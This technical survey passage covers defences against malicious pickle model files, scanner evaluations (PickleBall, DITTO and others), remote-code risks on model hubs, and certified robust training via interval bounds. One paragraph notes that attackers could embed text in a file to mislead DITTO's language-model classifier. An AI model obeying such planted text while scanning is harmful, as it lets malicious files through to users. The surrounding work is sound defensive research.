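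If PickleBall misses a class, it may reject a good model, but no attack gets through. The danger comes from including too much. In most of the analysers described so far, including too much only causes false alarms, while missing a possible behaviour means missing a fault. For 12 of the 16 libraries in the evaluation, PickleBall's policy allowed calls to 61 functions, although the models called only two. Many of the extra functions probably come from PyTorch's own permitted list, which PickleBall adopts because it can't analyse PyTorch's mixture of Python and C code.

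### What the PickleBall results show

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 good models and 84 malicious ones. It rejected all the malicious models and loaded 201 of the good ones (79.8 per cent), which produced the same outputs as under the normal loader. PyTorch's default loader also rejected all the malicious models but loaded only 157 of the good ones (62.3 per cent).

PickleBall's entire advantage over PyTorch's loader comes from 95 models in four libraries. PyTorch's loader rejected all of them, while PickleBall loaded 46. On the other 157 models, PickleBall did slightly worse because two speech models loaded a second pickle file while running and failed. The overall percentage therefore depends heavily on how many models from each library are in the sample.

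YOLO models, which detect objects in images, account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues blame inconsistent naming, since the files sometimes use a shorter name for a function than the library does. Qin and colleagues instead point to YOLO's use of potentially harmful functions. If the naming explanation is right, better engineering could fix most of the failures.

The perfect score on malicious models is weaker evidence than it seems, because existing scanners had already found 82 of the 84 files and the set therefore includes few attacks that those scanners miss. The other two files were built to get past scanners, but none of the 84 was designed to defeat PickleBall. An attacker who knew PickleBall's policy would try to do harm using only the functions it permits. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but leave open whether one is possible. Qin and colleagues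 inspected one of the 84 files, ran it in isolation and found it harmless, so PickleBall's rejection of that file was a false alarm.

The good models are not a random sample either. They come from 16 libraries that define their own model classes. Kellas and colleagues edited five of these libraries, changing up to about 100 lines of source code in each, so that their analysis framework could read the code.

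### Judging a call by its context

All three kinds of list classify functions by name, but some functions have both harmless and malicious uses. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. YOLO models use it harmlessly to fetch the method that runs their detection component, but an attacker could use it to fetch something else. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how the site lists the imports in each file and highlights suspicious ones, and warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof". In Qin and colleagues' survey, all 21 files that the site had labelled "unsafe" turned out to be harmless, and most were YOLO models that use `getattr`. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, carried the milder label "caution". Users will probably stop reading warnings that appear this often.

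DITTO, Qin and colleagues' scanner, examines what a file does with each function. It uses the framework's own loader to unpack the model, so it analyzes the same instructions that would normally run. It carries out the routine instructions but replaces the result of any suspect import or call with a symbol, much as interval analysis replaces a number with a range. It then keeps only the suspect steps and the steps they depend on, which cuts the record from an average of 2,995 steps to 404. From these, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, classifies the file as either only rebuilding a model or doing something else.

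Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with three other scanners on 959 good models and 92 malicious ones. The last two columns count only the files each tool successfully scanned.

| Scanner | Files scanned | Good models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

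The comparison favours DITTO because about two-thirds of the files, including the 21 harmless ones that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, came from the team's own study of where existing scanners fail. DITTO is slower than those scanners, taking about four seconds per file rather than a fraction of a second.

DITTO's verdict depends on the language model it uses, which is a bigger concern. With OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a command without doing damage. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it classified every file correctly. In seven of the default model's 20 false alarms over three runs, the output explained why the file was harmless but still labeled it malicious. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the model. The one attempt that Qin and colleagues describe failed, but a single test is too little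 to rely on. DITTO is best used to sort files for a human reviewer, who can check its short record of suspect steps.

### Scanners that reach no verdict

In *BEYOND F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the files that scanners fail to process. They built a test set with 70 malicious and 65 harmless kinds of file and ran three scanners on it. ModelScan scored 100 per cent on the usual measures of accuracy because every verdict it gave was correct. But it gave a verdict on only 67 of the 135 kinds and left 48 of the 70 malicious ones undecided. A company whose system treats "scan not completed" the same as "no problem found" would let all 48 through.

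ModelAudit gave a result for every kind of file and caught all 70 malicious kinds, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling flagged all 110 kinds it could judge, 50 of which were harmless, so its warnings did not help separate malicious files from harmless ones. Running the scanners together did not help much, because ModelAudit had already caught every malicious kind and the others could not correct its false alarms. Lan and colleagues created all the files themselves, and many of the harmless ones used custom loading steps that a strict scanner would be expected to flag, so the false-alarm rates for ordinary downloads could be much lower. The unfinished scans are the more useful finding, and Nice (2026), in *Detecting AI Pickling*, likewise warns against accepting or rejecting models based on a single scanner.

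### Code that comes with the model

Safetensors does not help if the repository also contains Python code that has to run. A model with a new design often needs such code because the standard libraries don't yet support it. Users of Hugging Face's library let it run by setting an option called `trust_remote_code`, which gives the author's code the same access to the machine as any other program they run. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom loading code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.7 per cent.

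To find the code that could run during loading, the researchers built a call graph, a map of which functions call which, starting from the files the loader opens first. Of 128,487 Python files on five model-sharing sites, 67,009 could run at this stage. They then ran three general-purpose static analysers on these files. On Hugging Face, Bandit flagged 7.7 per cent of the repositories with custom code, CodeQL 5.2 per cent and Semgrep 4.6 per cent.

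Most of these warnings have little bearing on safety. About 78 per cent of Bandit's were for `assert` statements, which check that a condition holds. Another 11 per cent were for passwords written into the code. Many of those are probably false alarms, because Bandit flags any text stored in a variable with "token" in its name, and in a language model's code such variables usually hold pieces of text or special markers. The word "token" may also explain why 98 per cent of CodeQL's warnings were about comparing secrets in an unsafe way. Semgrep's results are more relevant, since about two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified involved loading untrusted data, often through pickle.

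None of these three tools is designed to recognise malicious intent. Siddiq and colleagues also searched for known malware patterns, and 7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories matched at least one. But 83 per cent of the matches were for a 3D-graphics file format, and the search found no clear evidence of malware. The pickle scanners also found nothing in the loading code, because they inspect model files and not Python source.

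A policy like PickleBall's would be hard to apply here, because the author's code defines the model class and there is no trusted library to derive the policy from. The alternative is to run the code in a sandbox, an environment without access to the rest of the machine. None of the five sites provided one for loading models when Siddiq and colleagues reviewed their safeguards in October 2025. Some users in the online discussions they studied thought that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to read a model's description.

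## Training on interval bounds

A downloaded model with no hidden code can still misclassify an image after a change too small to notice. Certified training aims to rule out such changes with a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that all recent leading methods are built around interval bounds, which are computed with the same arithmetic that DEBAR uses to find a logarithm of zero.

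### The worst loss within the radius

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the average loss on the training images. Robust training replaces each image's loss with the largest loss that any image within the radius ε would produce. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over all training pairs (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x′, y) over every x′ within ε of x ]

where x is an image, y its correct class and L the loss.

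The maximum inside the brackets is hard to compute because n ReLUs create up to 2ⁿ cases, and the worst image may lie in any of them. Finding the exact maximum is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Training would need to find this maximum many times for every image.

Adversarial training uses an attack to find an image within the radius that has a high loss, and trains on that image. Its loss is a lower bound on the worst loss, because a better attack might find an image with a higher one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still read correctly after an attack with 200 steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network read it as a two.

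Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the bound is low, the worst-case loss is at least as low, even against attacks that haven't been invented yet.

The first methods of this kind appeared in 2017 and 2018. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) use a convex shape to enclose all the outputs the network can produce for inputs within the radius, and check that the predicted class is the same everywhere in the shape. DiffAI (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) makes abstract interpretation differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to improve the analysis. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) extends DiffAI to much deeper networks and reports that the earliest attempts at provable training could handle at most two convolutional layers.

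### Passing intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest of these analyses. Every value in the network has a lower bound l and an upper bound u. For weighted sums it is easier to work with the centre μ = (l + u)/2 and the radius r = (u − l)/2. If a layer computes Wz + b, then

- the new centre is Wμ + b
- the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed

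The radius is computed from the absolute values of the weights because an input that can move by r in either direction can move the output by up to |w|r in either direction. IBP adds these amounts to cover the case where all the inputs move the output the same way. For 2a − 3b + 1, where a is within 0.1 of 1 and b is within 0.2 of 0.5, the centre is 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5 and the radius is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the result lies in [0.7, 2.3].

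ReLU never decreases, so IBP simply applies it to both bounds. For example, [−1, 2] becomes [0, 2].

IBP's last step is to compute a lower bound on each margin. Gowal and colleagues merge the subtraction of the two scores into the last layer and bound the margin directly. Subtracting the upper bound of the rival's score from the lower bound of the correct class's score would give a looser bound. In the toy classifier with scores 3x and 2x, where separate intervals raised a false alarm, merging gives (3 − 2)x = x, and the proof succeeds.

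The usual classification loss depends only on the margins m₁, m₂ and so on:

L = ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …)

It falls as any margin grows. Putting the lower bounds in place of the margins therefore gives a number at least as large as the worst loss within the radius. Gowal and colleagues minimise a mixture of the two:

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (loss computed from the lower bounds)

Every step in computing the bounds has a gradient almost everywhere, so training proceeds as usual. The bounds take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

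Training at the full radius from the start seldom works, because the intervals of an untrained network are so wide that the loss gives little guidance. Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training, then slowly raise ε to its target and lower κ to 1/2. A final ε larger than the radius used in testing often improves the result on new images.

### Weights that do not cancel

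A small network shows how this loss affects the weights. It has one input x, which may lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], and two hidden neurons, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x). Each hidden neuron's interval has centre 0.5 and radius 0.1.

Suppose the margin is h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. Since h₁ and h₂ are always equal, the true margin is 0.1 and the network is robust. IBP computes a centre of 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1 and a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives [−0.1, 0.3]. This interval includes negative values, so it does not prove robustness. Merging the last layer does not help, because bounding h₁ and h₂ separately has already discarded their shared dependence on x.

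If the margin is 0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂ − 0.1 instead, the centre is 0.2 and the radius is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, so IBP gives [0.14, 0.26]. The true margin is 0.6x − 0.1, which covers exactly that range. Both weights are positive, so both terms are smallest at the same x, and the worst case that IBP assumes can occur.

Training can improve the bound without changing what the network computes. If the margin h₁ − h₂ + 0.1 becomes 0.25h₁ − 0.25h₂ + 0.1, it is still always 0.1, but its interval shrinks to [0.05, 0.15] and the proof succeeds. The loss computed from the lower bound falls from 0.74 to 0.67. Gradient descent on this loss therefore shrinks weights whose effects cancel, even where the cancellation is harmless, and favours weights whose effects reinforce each other.

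Training on interval bounds makes networks less flexible, since they often work by comparing features that depend on the same pixels. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out when the intervals are exact for a two-layer network without ReLUs. Each input reaches each output through several hidden neurons, and its effect along each path is the product of two weights. The intervals are exact only if, for every input and output, no two of these products have opposite signs.

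Requiring exact intervals severely restricts a network. In a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, d² signs determine whether each input raises or lowers each output, and exact intervals leave only 2d − 1 of them free. For d = 100, that is 199 out of 10,000. A network with exact intervals could not, for example, compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Mao and colleagues have also formalized their proofs in Lean.

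### What the first IBP networks achieved

Gowal and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives the networks' certified accuracy beside the earlier results they were compared with in that work. An exact solver had up to ten minutes for each image. The last column shows how much could be proved using intervals alone.

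| Images and radius | Earlier result | IBP training, exact solver | IBP training, intervals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.3% | 97.8% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 80.7% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.9% | 50.0% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.8% | 32.0% | 31.6% |

The crudest bounds gave the best results at three of the four settings, which was a surprise in 2018 because researchers had assumed that better certificates would need more refined bounds. At the larger radii, the solver proved little that interval bounds had not, because training had produced networks that suit interval bounds. IBP was also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

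The figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 required an extra loss from adversarial training, according to a footnote in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). With IBP alone, certified accuracy was 27.1 per cent, barely above the 26.7 per cent that the same paper lists for another method from 2018. Two of the IBP paper's authors also worked on this later paper, so the correction is probably reliable.

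Gowal and colleagues also trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, its certified accuracy was 6.1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The network classified only 16 per cent of the unaltered images correctly, against 51 per cent for the same design with ordinary training.

### Better bounds at the start, and shorter schedules

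IBP training was fast per step, but small changes to the schedule could make it diverge. Zhang and colleagues tried to stabilize it with CROWN, a tighter analysis that is mathematically identical to DeepPoly. In the tiny network, CROWN's backward substitution would replace h₁ − h₂ + 0.1 with x − x + 0.1, giving the correct answer of 0.1.

Full CROWN is too slow for training large networks. To bound a ReLU, it needs the range of that ReLU's input, which it computes with another backward pass for every neuron in every layer. CROWN-IBP computes these ranges with interval arithmetic and runs the backward pass only for the margins, at most one per class.

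The training loss then uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds:

(1 − β) × (IBP bound) + β × (CROWN-IBP bound)

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the guarantee still holds. Zhang and colleagues usually start with β = 1, when IBP's bounds are loosest, and reduce it to 0 as training proceeds. In their own runs on CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 29.2 to 33.1 per cent at a radius of 8/255. At 2/255, where they kept β at 1 throughout, it rose from 44.8 to 54.0 per cent. The tighter bound was thus worth keeping throughout training at the smaller radius, but was mainly useful early in training at the larger one.

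Training schedules remained long. A later version of CROWN-IBP made 2,000 passes through the data and raised ε during 900 of them. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced much of this length to two problems.

The size of the starting weights affects how quickly the intervals widen from layer to layer. On average, a layer with n inputs per neuron multiplies their width by n/2 times the average absolute value of its weights. With a common way of choosing starting weights, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs, so the bounds are useless after a few such layers. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

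The other problem is dead neurons. A ReLU whose input is always negative outputs 0, an interval of zero width, so IBP training tends to switch neurons off. A neuron that is off for every image contributes nothing to the classification. Shi and colleagues add batch normalisation after every layer to recentre the inputs to the ReLUs. They also penalise wide bounds and too many dead neurons while ε rises. They reached 35.0 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after 160 passes, and estimate that training took 20 to 60 times less computation than with earlier methods.

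The new starting weights reduce the scale of the intervals so that training starts from usable numbers, but they do not make the analysis more precise. Mao and colleagues point out that making all the weights smaller narrows the true range of the outputs as much as it narrows the intervals.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Training on CROWN's bounds usually gave worse networks than training on IBP's, although CROWN's bounds are tighter. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) compared five kinds of bound on the same MNIST network at a radius of 0.3. It scored each bound's tightness by how much that bound could prove, across many radii, about a network trained in the ordinary way.

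| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy | Loss without jumps? | Low sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (β = 1 throughout) | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

hBox and DeepZ both keep linear relations between neurons, as CROWN does, but treat ReLUs differently. hBox falls back on a plain interval for any ReLU that might be on or off, so its bounds are never looser than IBP's. Jovanović and colleagues prove that with perfect optimisation, training on bounds that are always tighter could never give lower certified accuracy. hBox did worse than IBP all the same, so the trouble must lie in how gradient descent copes with the loss.

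They propose two causes. The first is that some losses are discontinuous in the weights. When a ReLU's input z may be positive or negative, CROWN uses either 0 or z as its lower bound, whichever encloses the smaller area. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and a trainable weight w. At w = −0.01, CROWN uses 0, which gives a lower bound of 1 on the output. At w = 0.01 it uses z, which can be as low as −0.99, and the bound drops to 0.01. The true minimum is 1 in both cases, and IBP computes it exactly. The gradient gives only the slope at the current weights, so it doesn't account for the drop.

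The other cause is sensitivity. For an undecided ReLU with input in [l, u], CROWN and DeepZ use an upper line with slope u/(u − l), and both l and u depend on the weights of earlier layers. These ratios compound across layers, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by the degree of these polynomials when the first layer's weights move along a line. For two ReLU layers of 100 neurons, the degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case. A loss built from such high-degree polynomials can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck. The IBP bound is piecewise linear along the same line, however deep the network.

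This explanation fits the broad pattern but does not predict the ranking. CROWN-IBP's loss has both flaws and DeepZ's has only one, yet CROWN-IBP did better in all six comparisons that Jovanović and colleagues ran. On one network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it even beat IBP, by 41.1 to 40.4 per cent. The researchers also tried to repair the flawed bounds, but removing one flaw usually made another worse, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

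### Networks that adapt to their bounds

Tightness also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify an MNIST network trained with IBP at a radius of 0.3 by three methods. Intervals certified 89.3 per cent of the test images, CROWN 34.7 per cent and Wong and Kolter's method 2.2 per cent. On an ordinary network, intervals usually certify the least of the three. Intervals can give a tighter bound even on a single ReLU. If the ReLU's input lies in [−1, 2], IBP gives a lower bound of 0 on its output, while CROWN's lower line goes down to −1.

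Mao and colleagues measured how far this adaptation goes by dividing the true width of a network's output range by the width that IBP computes. A ratio of 1 means that the intervals are exact. In the tiny network, the ratio is 0 for the margin h₁ − h₂ + 0.1 and 1 for 0.5h₁ + 0.1h₂ − 0.1. In a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden neurons, the average true width is only about 0.056 of the average computed width, and this figure shrinks exponentially as layers are added.

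For real networks, the ratio is estimated from very small changes to the input. A four-layer CIFAR-10 network had a ratio of 0.001 after adversarial training at 2/255 and 0.80 after IBP training. At 8/255 the ratios were 0.007 and 0.98. The IBP-trained network's intervals were almost exact at this larger radius, but its standard accuracy was 42.2 per cent, compared with 69.3 per cent for adversarial training. IBP training seems to lose accuracy because it does not allow weights to cancel.

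A second explanation for IBP's success, besides its smooth loss, is that gradient descent can change the network so that interval bounds become nearly exact. Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on the radius ε. In a series of small networks, IBP training gave lower certified accuracy than less restrictive methods when ε was 0.005 or less, and higher when it was 0.01 or more. Mao and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generally require such exact intervals. Two later methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, use interval bounds more sparingly by combining them with attacks.

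The analysis also suggests that IBP networks should be wide rather than deep, because extra depth loosens intervals much faster than extra width. Certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers but kept rising with width. Greater width usually improved certified accuracy on test images too, but with plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, doubling the width lowered it from 34.2 to 34.0 per cent. Mao and colleagues report this result but write that greater width improved certified test accuracy in every setting.

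### Smoothing the loss

A more direct test of the explanation by Jovanović and colleagues is to remove the jumps and see whether tight bounds then give better results. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over weights drawn from a normal distribution around them. For ReLU(x + w) + 1, CROWN's bound drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero. Averaged over values of w with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is about 0.54 at w = 0 and changes gradually on both sides.

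The averaged loss provably has no jumps, has a gradient everywhere, and has shallower local minima. The right spread depends on the problem. If it is too small, unwanted local minima remain, and if it is too large, the minima that training should find also disappear.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. PGPE changes the weights at random, evaluates the loss with each change and with its opposite, and moves towards whichever gives the lower loss. It needs no gradients, so it works with any bound, but it takes 256 evaluations per step. RGS averages the gradients at two nearby sets of weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but it isn't guaranteed to follow the averaged loss where the loss jumps.

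The table shows certified accuracy for a small network, with a complete verifier doing the certifying in every case.

| Images and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

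With PGPE, DeepPoly beats IBP in every row, as the explanation predicts. Across all four columns, however, DeepPoly with PGPE gives the best network only at the smaller radii, and at 8/255 it does slightly worse than DeepPoly without PGPE. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because only the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks.

Results on a somewhat larger CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 also weaken the paradox. DeepPoly with ordinary gradients reached 53.2 per cent, while IBP reached only 45.4. RGS raised DeepPoly's figure to 54.9, so most of the advantage existed without smoothing. Tight bounds seem to train well at small radii as long as the network is large enough to benefit, and the jumps seem to be a real but limited obstacle.

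Computation is the bigger obstacle. IBP reached 56.0 per cent on a network with about 60 times as many parameters, and DeepPoly was too computationally demanding to run on a network of that size. RGS only doubles the computation needed for DeepPoly training, so faster smoothing would not remove this obstacle.

### What intervals can and cannot prove

Although IBP training restricts the weights heavily, accurate networks that intervals can certify do exist. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs and any tolerance δ, there is a ReLU network that stays within δ of the function. Interval analysis of the same network on any box of inputs gives the function's true range to within δ.

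The proof works because many networks compute the same function, and intervals suit some of them better than others. Consider the function that is 1 for x below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0. Two ways to write it are

- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x in [0, 2], the true range is [0, 1]. Interval bounds are [−1, 2] for the sum and exactly [0, 1] for the nested version, because the outer ReLU cuts off the impossible values. Baader and colleagues generalize this idea. They cut the function into thin horizontal slices, build a network for each slice whose output cannot leave the slice, and add the networks together. Only about four slices can then contribute error to the bounds.

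The theorem proves that such networks exist but doesn't provide a way to train them. Each slice is made of small bumps on a grid, and a grid with only ten points per input would have 10³⁰⁷² points for a CIFAR-10 image. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most other activation functions in use. It also shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no construction can be efficient in general, even starting from a network that is already robust. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a corresponding theorem for networks that compute with rounded numbers.

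*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) seems to contradict the existence proof that the same three researchers published two years earlier. It shows that interval analysis cannot fully certify any ReLU network on a certain dataset of three points. The points are at −2, 0 and 2, and the middle one is in a different class from the others. The class boundaries are at −1 and 1, so a perfect classifier is robust around each point at every radius below 1. Full certification, as the paper defines it, requires interval analysis to prove this for every such radius using one network.

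A network that outputs 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), where a positive output means the middle class, classifies every point correctly. For x within 0.9 of zero, the output lies in [0.1, 1], but interval analysis gives [−0.8, 1]. It bounds the two ReLU terms separately, so the lower bound subtracts 0.9 for each, as if x could be 0.9 and −0.9 at once. Interval analysis can therefore prove that the output stays positive around zero only for radii below 0.5.

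A steeper network with output 1 − 10 × ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10 × ReLU(−x − 0.9) does better. It has the same boundaries, and both ReLUs are exactly 0 whenever x is within 0.9 of zero. Intervals can certify the middle point up to a radius of 0.95. Replacing 0.9 with 0.99 and 10 with 100 raises the limit to 0.995. Baader and colleagues' theorem implies that for each radius below 1, some network works. But each of these networks fails at some larger radius that is still below 1, and the impossibility theorem shows that no design avoids this. The two theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues' theorem allows a different network for each radius, while the impossibility theorem requires the same network for all of them.

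Mirman and colleagues also give a stricter limit for networks with a single hidden layer. If points of alternating class lie 2 apart on a line, interval analysis cannot certify any such network at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. At a radius of 0.5, the limit applies to nine or more points. The radius is fixed here, and the result is compatible with the existence theorem for a different reason, which is that Baader and colleagues use many layers.

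Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for why certified accuracy is lower than standard accuracy on photographs. The three-point theorem is a weak explanation, because it depends on regions that come arbitrarily close to each other. But a benchmark fixes one radius, and wherever that radius leaves a gap between the classes, there is a network that intervals can certify. Baader and colleagues conclude that when training does not find such a network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimiser failed.

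## Combining attacks with bounds in the training loss

IBP training penalises worst cases that often cannot occur, which lowers accuracy. Adversarial training avoids this drop in accuracy but produces networks that verifiers can rarely prove robust. Since 2022, the leading methods have used both an attack and interval bounds in the training loss.

A very small network shows what there is to gain. It has one input x, which may lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and its margin over a single rival class is 0.5 + 2 × ReLU(x) − x. This equals 0.5 + x when x is positive and 0.5 − x when x is negative, so the margin is smallest at x = 0, where it is 0.5. The loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which makes the true worst loss 0.47. Interval arithmetic bounds ReLU(x) and x separately and puts the margin as low as −0.5, for a loss of 0.97. An attack can report at most 0.47. In general,

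loss at the attack point ≤ worst loss ≤ loss from the interval bounds

For a real image nobody knows the middle number, and the outer two can be far apart.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack in this kind of training is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random image within the radius ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign tells, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss.
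3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put any pixel that has left the permitted range back at the nearest limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the image with the highest loss.

Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. In the small network, suppose PGD starts at x = 0.7 with a step of 0.25. It moves to 0.45, 0.2 and −0.05, then jumps back and forth across zero. The highest loss it finds is 0.46, at x = −0.05, where the margin is 0.55. This is slightly below the true worst loss. On a real network, PGD can also stop at a local maximum and miss a much higher one elsewhere.

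### A small box around the attack

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions. SABR first runs PGD to find an attack point, then passes intervals through the network for a small box around that point instead of for the whole region. A ratio λ sets the radius of the box relative to ε, so with ε = 8/255 and λ = 0.1, the radius is 0.8/255.

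The box has to stay inside the permitted region, so SABR may have to shift the box's centre. If the attack has raised a pixel by the full 8/255, SABR puts the centre at 7.2/255 above the original value, so the interval for that pixel runs from 6.4/255 to 8/255 above it.

In the small network, a ratio of 0.1 gives the box [−0.15, 0.05] around the attack point. Interval arithmetic then gives a margin of at least 0.45, and so a loss of at most 0.49. This is much closer to the true value of 0.47 than the bound of 0.97 for the whole region.

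However, SABR's loss is not an upper bound on the worst loss in the region, because a worse image may lie outside the box. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a box with a tenth of the region's radius fills only 10⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume.

Shrinking the box narrows the output intervals more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues found that most layers of weighted sums widen intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, whatever the size of the box. With ReLUs the size matters, because in trained networks their inputs are more often negative than positive. If a ReLU's input interval is centred on −1 with a radius of 0.5, the whole interval is negative and the output is exactly 0. With a radius of 1.5 the output interval is [0, 0.5], and with a radius of 3 it is [0, 2], so doubling the radius quadruples the output width. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output width grows faster than the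 input width whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones.

They also counted how many ReLUs were on in networks trained on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, and how many could be on or off within that radius.

| Training method | ReLUs on, for a given image | ReLUs undecided over the whole region |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 26.2% | 1.2% |
| SABR | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 36.5% | 65.5% |

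Networks trained with SABR have nearly as many working neurons as adversarially trained networks, and far fewer ReLUs that are undecided for a verifier. SABR's loss also conflicts less with ordinary accuracy than IBP's does. The cosine similarity between its gradient and that of the ordinary loss was 0.81, compared with 0.56 for IBP (1 would mean that the two gradients point in the same direction).

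*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) applies the idea beyond classifiers, using a ratio of 0.1 to train variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data and rebuild it. It reports better results in preliminary tests than with full-sized boxes.

### Mixing the losses directly

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that a simpler recipe works about as well. Their MTL-IBP computes the loss at the attack point and the IBP loss for the whole region, and takes a weighted average:

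α × (loss from the bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss at the attack point)

With α = 0.1, a bound loss of 3.0 and an attack loss of 0.5, the combined loss is 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75. The formula resembles the mixture Gowal and colleagues used in 2018, but it uses the attacked image instead of the unaltered one, and α stays fixed while ε rises to its target.

CC-IBP instead averages the margins, then computes the loss. With a single rival class, losses of 3.0 and 0.5 correspond to margins of −2.95 and 0.43. The weighted average of the margins is 0.09, which gives a loss of 0.65. A third variant, Exp-IBP, averages the logarithms of the losses and gives a loss of 0.60. CC-IBP and Exp-IBP never give a higher loss than MTL-IBP for the same α, so they tend to need a larger α for the same effect.

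De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if the loss rises continuously with a parameter α, from the attack loss at α = 0 to the bound loss at α = 1. All three mixtures are expressive. So is SABR, with λ serving as α. Its box is just the attack point at λ = 0 and the whole region at λ = 1, and each larger box contains the smaller ones, so the loss can only rise as λ increases.

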